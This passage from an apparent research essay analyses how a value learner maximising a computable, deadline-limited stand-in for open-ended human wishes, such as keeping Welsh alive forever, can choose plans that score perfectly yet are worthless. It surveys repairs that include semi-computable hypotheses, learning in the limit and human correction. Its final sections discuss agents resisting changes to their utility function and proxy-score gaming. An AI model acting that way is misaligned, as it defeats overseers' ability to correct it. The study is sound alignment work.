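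In the second case, the person wants Welsh never to die out, and the stand-in gives 1 if people still speak it after 100 years. The stand-in can err only by overstating the true value, because a language that lasts forever also lasts 100 years.

| Wish | Plan | Score | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cure at some time | Succeeds within 100 years with probability 0.9, otherwise never | 0.9 | 0.9 |
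| Find a cure at some time | Succeeds within 100 years with probability 0.5, otherwise certainly later | 0.5 | 1 |
| Never lose Welsh | Safe for 100 years, then certain to fail | 1 | 0 |
| Never lose Welsh | Fails within 100 years with probability 0.1, otherwise never | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The learner chooses the wrong plan for both wishes, but it loses much more on Welsh. For the cure, it chooses a plan worth 0.9 over one worth 1. No plan is worth more than 1, so choosing a plan with a score of 0.9 can never lose more than 0.1. For Welsh, it chooses a plan worth 0 over one worth 0.9, and the mistake can't be detected from the chosen plan's perfect score.

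The stand-in for the cure can do harm. If the only promising research will take 101 years, it scores 0, and the learner will prefer a quick project with a 1 percent chance of success. But the best score is then only 0.01, so anyone who looks at it can see that the learner may be missing something.

The stand-in for Welsh gets more dangerous as the machine gets better at finding plans. Suppose one plan keeps Welsh alive for 100 years with probability 0.998 and makes it secure after that. Another plan raises the probability to 0.999 by spending money meant for later years early, but this dooms the language afterwards. A perfect maximizer chooses the second plan, gaining 0.001 in score and losing 0.998 in true value. A less thorough machine might never find the second plan.

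Using a computable stand-in that never overstates the value of keeping Welsh alive doesn't solve this problem. For any history in which Welsh lasts forever, there are histories that are identical for n years but in which Welsh then dies. Those histories are worth 0, so the stand-in gives them at most 0. They converge to the original history as n grows, and a computable utility is continuous, so the stand-in must also give the original at most 0. Such a stand-in is useless because it never gives any history a positive value.

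The danger depends on whether a program can approximate the utility from below or from above. The wish for a cure is lower semi-computable, so cutting it off at a deadline gives a safe underestimate. The wish that Welsh survive is upper semi-computable, so a deadline gives an overestimate. If someone wants researchers to find a cure and never lose it, a 100-year stand-in can err either way. It underestimates the utility if the cure is found after the deadline and never lost, and overestimates it if the cure is found before the deadline and lost afterward.

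### How long a horizon is enough

A longer horizon is usually better, but no horizon is safe for every plan. For any horizon of H years, some plan may keep Welsh alive for H years and let it die in the next.

For any single plan in a known world, a long enough horizon does exist. The probabilities that Welsh dies in year 1, year 2, year 3 and so on add up to at most 1, so the probability that it dies after year H shrinks to 0 as H grows. But no program can find a suitable H for every world. Suppose Welsh dies in year n if a program q halts after n steps, and never dies if q runs forever. If we could calculate an H for which the probability of a later death was below 1/2, we could solve the halting problem by running q for H steps, because if q hadn't halted by then, it never would.

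We can use knowledge about a particular world to choose a horizon. Suppose humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of going extinct each year, whatever anyone does, and the person only wants Welsh to last as long as people do. The probability that anyone is left to lose Welsh after year H is 0.999ᴴ, so a stand-in with horizon H can overstate a plan's value by at most that much. The limit is about 0.90 for a horizon of 100 years and 0.01 for 4,603 years. This calculation fails if the risk of extinction might fall to zero.

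### Admitting semi-computable hypotheses

The table shows how a value learner would treat the doomed plan under each of several repairs. The plan keeps Welsh safe for 100 years and then certainly fails.

| Repair | Does the learner reject the doomed plan? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-computable hypotheses | Yes, if it can work out the plan's long-run odds | Those odds may be uncomputable |
| Learning in the limit | Once its guess is right | It can't tell when that is |
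| Expectations about events | If the expectations reflect the later failure | No example of lasting success to learn from |
| Worst case after the horizon | It values the doomed plan at 0, but the good plan too | It can't choose between plans |
| Correction by people | If someone notices in time | Some mistakes are irreversible |

The most direct repair is to add the missing candidates. Unlike computable utilities, lower semi-computable ones are easy to list. One can take every program that reads a history and prints numbers, ignore any number lower than an earlier one, and limit the rest to the range from −10 to 10. Every program then defines a lower semi-computable utility, and every such utility in this range appears on the list. Reversing the signs gives the upper semi-computable ones.

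The new candidates greatly change what the learner concludes. Suppose it gives a probability of 1/2 to the button preference with no deadline and divides the other half among the deadlines as before. If the person says that a press on day 11 would be as good as one on day one, that rules out every deadline of 10 days or less. The remaining deadlines started with a total probability of 1/2 × 2⁻¹⁰, so the probability of no deadline rises to 1/(1 + 2⁻¹⁰), or about 99.9 percent. The person's answers still can't prove that there is no deadline, but the learner will now value a press on day one million almost as highly as the person does.

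This repair can cause difficulty when the learner has to act. In a finite Markov decision process with known probabilities, the difficulty is small because a program can calculate the chance that a plan keeps Welsh alive forever. An agent like AIXI, which considers every computable environment, can approach the value of a plan for finding a cure from below, but the value of a plan for keeping Welsh alive may not even be limit-computable. So unless the designer limits the environments the agent considers, the repair works least well for wishes like keeping Welsh alive, which need it most.

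### Learning in the limit

In 1965, the philosopher Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist Mark Gold independently studied what programs can do if they are allowed to revise their answers. Gold then applied the idea to learning. In his model, a learner receives an endless series of examples and makes a guess after each one. It succeeds if from some point on its guess is correct and never changes, even though it can't detect when it has reached that point.

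Whether this is possible depends on the kind of evidence. Suppose a person either has some deadline for the button or has none, and the learner is told only about days on which a press would be welcome. Gold's argument shows that no learner can succeed in every case. We mention day one repeatedly until the learner guesses a deadline of one day, which it must eventually do because that could be the truth. Then we add day two until it guesses a deadline of two days, and so on. Every day eventually gets mentioned, which is correct for someone with no deadline, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it never settles on the right answer.

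If the learner can also hear "no", the problem is easy. It asks about each day in turn and guesses that there is no deadline until the person says that some day would be too late, so it changes its guess at most once. Someone who only watches what others welcome never gets a "no", but can get one by asking about unwelcome cases. A value learner should therefore ask questions as well as observe.

The same method works for any list of computable candidates that a program can generate. The learner always guesses the first candidate that the answers haven't yet refuted. But the true utility must be on the list, so this repair also needs a wider hypothesis class.

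*What is ambitious value learning?* describes value learning under almost ideal conditions. The learner has unlimited computing power and can observe people in any simulated situation, even with false memories. It learns an explicit utility function over histories, which an AI then maximizes. With these assumptions, the essay sets aside practical problems such as acting on the utility function before it has converged. A real machine has to act after finitely many answers, when its guess may still be wrong.

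The order of the guesses can limit the damage. A learner that starts by assuming Welsh should last forever wastes some effort on later centuries if the person only cares about the next 200 years. But if it starts with 200 years and the person means forever, it may choose a plan that lets the language eventually die out. When a person wants something to last, it is therefore safer to start with the guess that has no deadline.

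### Expectations and worst cases

A machine could also learn people's expectations about events, as Demski's proposal suggests, though Kosoy's objection that such expectations can be uncomputable still applies. Lambert describes something similar in current use, the outcome reward model, which estimates at each token of an answer the probability that the finished answer will be correct. Developers train it on finished answers that they label 1 if correct and 0 if not.

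For wishes about an endless future, one of the two kinds of label is missing. If we trained such a model on the fates of languages, we could label the dead ones 0, but we could never label a language 1, because we can't observe it lasting forever. For wishes that something happen at some time, we could confirm only successes. The developers would have to use people's opinions about unfinished histories instead, and these are hard to check. A verifier that judges whether a plan "would keep Welsh alive forever" gives such an opinion. It can reject the doomed plan if the text shows why the plan would later fail, which a 100-year stand-in would never do.

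The learner could also keep the horizon and assume the worst about everything after it, as with Wyeth and Hutter's Choquet integral. For the cure, the worst case is that researchers find nothing after year 100, so the value is the same as under the stand-in. For Welsh, the worst case is that the language dies in year 101, so every plan is worth 0 and the learner has no reason to prefer any of them.

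To get a useful answer, the designer has to limit how bad the later years can be. A fixed limit on the yearly risk isn't enough, because even a risk of one in a million each year makes eventual extinction certain. The risk has to fall quickly. If the risk in year n is at most 1/n², the probability of surviving every year after the first 100 is at least

(1 − 1/101²) × (1 − 1/102²) × … = 100/101,

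or about 99 percent. With a risk of 1/n, the product is 0. So the designer needs a reason to believe that each plan makes the language steadily safer. Applying the same assumption to every plan would bring back the original mistake, because the doomed plan would get a value of about 0.99 and the good plan about 0.89.

### Keeping the objective open to correction

Finally, people could keep the power to change the machine's objective. For example, it might use a 100-year stand-in while people review its plans every ten years and extend the horizon each time. At the first review, the doomed plan would no longer look perfect, because the new horizon would include the years after the failure. If the machine could still change course, the language might survive.

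Extending the horizon does not always help. If the deadline for finding the cure is fixed at 100 years, a plan that scores 0.9 is worth at least 0.9, provided the machine carries it out. If the deadline moves at every review, the machine can always plan to do the research in the last decade. If waiting has any small advantage, it will postpone the research at each review and never do it, even though each plan scores highly. A moving horizon is therefore suitable when the wish is for something to last, but a wish for something to happen needs a fixed one.

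The machine also has to accept the changes. Hibbard proves that, under some common assumptions, an agent able to modify its own utility function would not choose to. If an agent maximizes a 100-year stand-in for the wish that Welsh last forever, replacing the stand-in with the wish itself would usually lead to a lower score by the stand-in. Lambert notes that utility functions learned from people's preferences may conflict with corrigibility, an AI system's capacity to cooperate when its creators try to correct it.

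A value learner that treats corrections as evidence has less reason to resist them, since they help it find the true utility. Everitt and Hutter's restriction would also discourage it from manipulating what people tell it. But if its candidates are all deadlines, telling it "I meant forever" will only make it choose a later one. People must be able to add new candidates, not just provide evidence about the old ones. The learner can't assign a value to such a change in advance, because Dewey's formula averages only over the existing candidates.

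Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that suit their roles and that the people affected have negotiated, rather than a complete utility function for a person. An assistant drafting this year's budget for Welsh schools would then need a standard for a good budget, and people would still decide what the survival of Welsh is worth. This avoids having to evaluate endless histories, as long as the tasks are small and someone checks their combined effects.

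People can't evaluate an endless history either, so their corrections won't always be right. But they understand the word "forever" and can object to a plan that abandons the language in year 101, even if its score is perfect. Correction works best when the machine explains what its plans would do after the horizon and avoids irreversible steps. Avoiding those steps may sometimes rule out the best available option, such as letting an old archive close to pay for a school.
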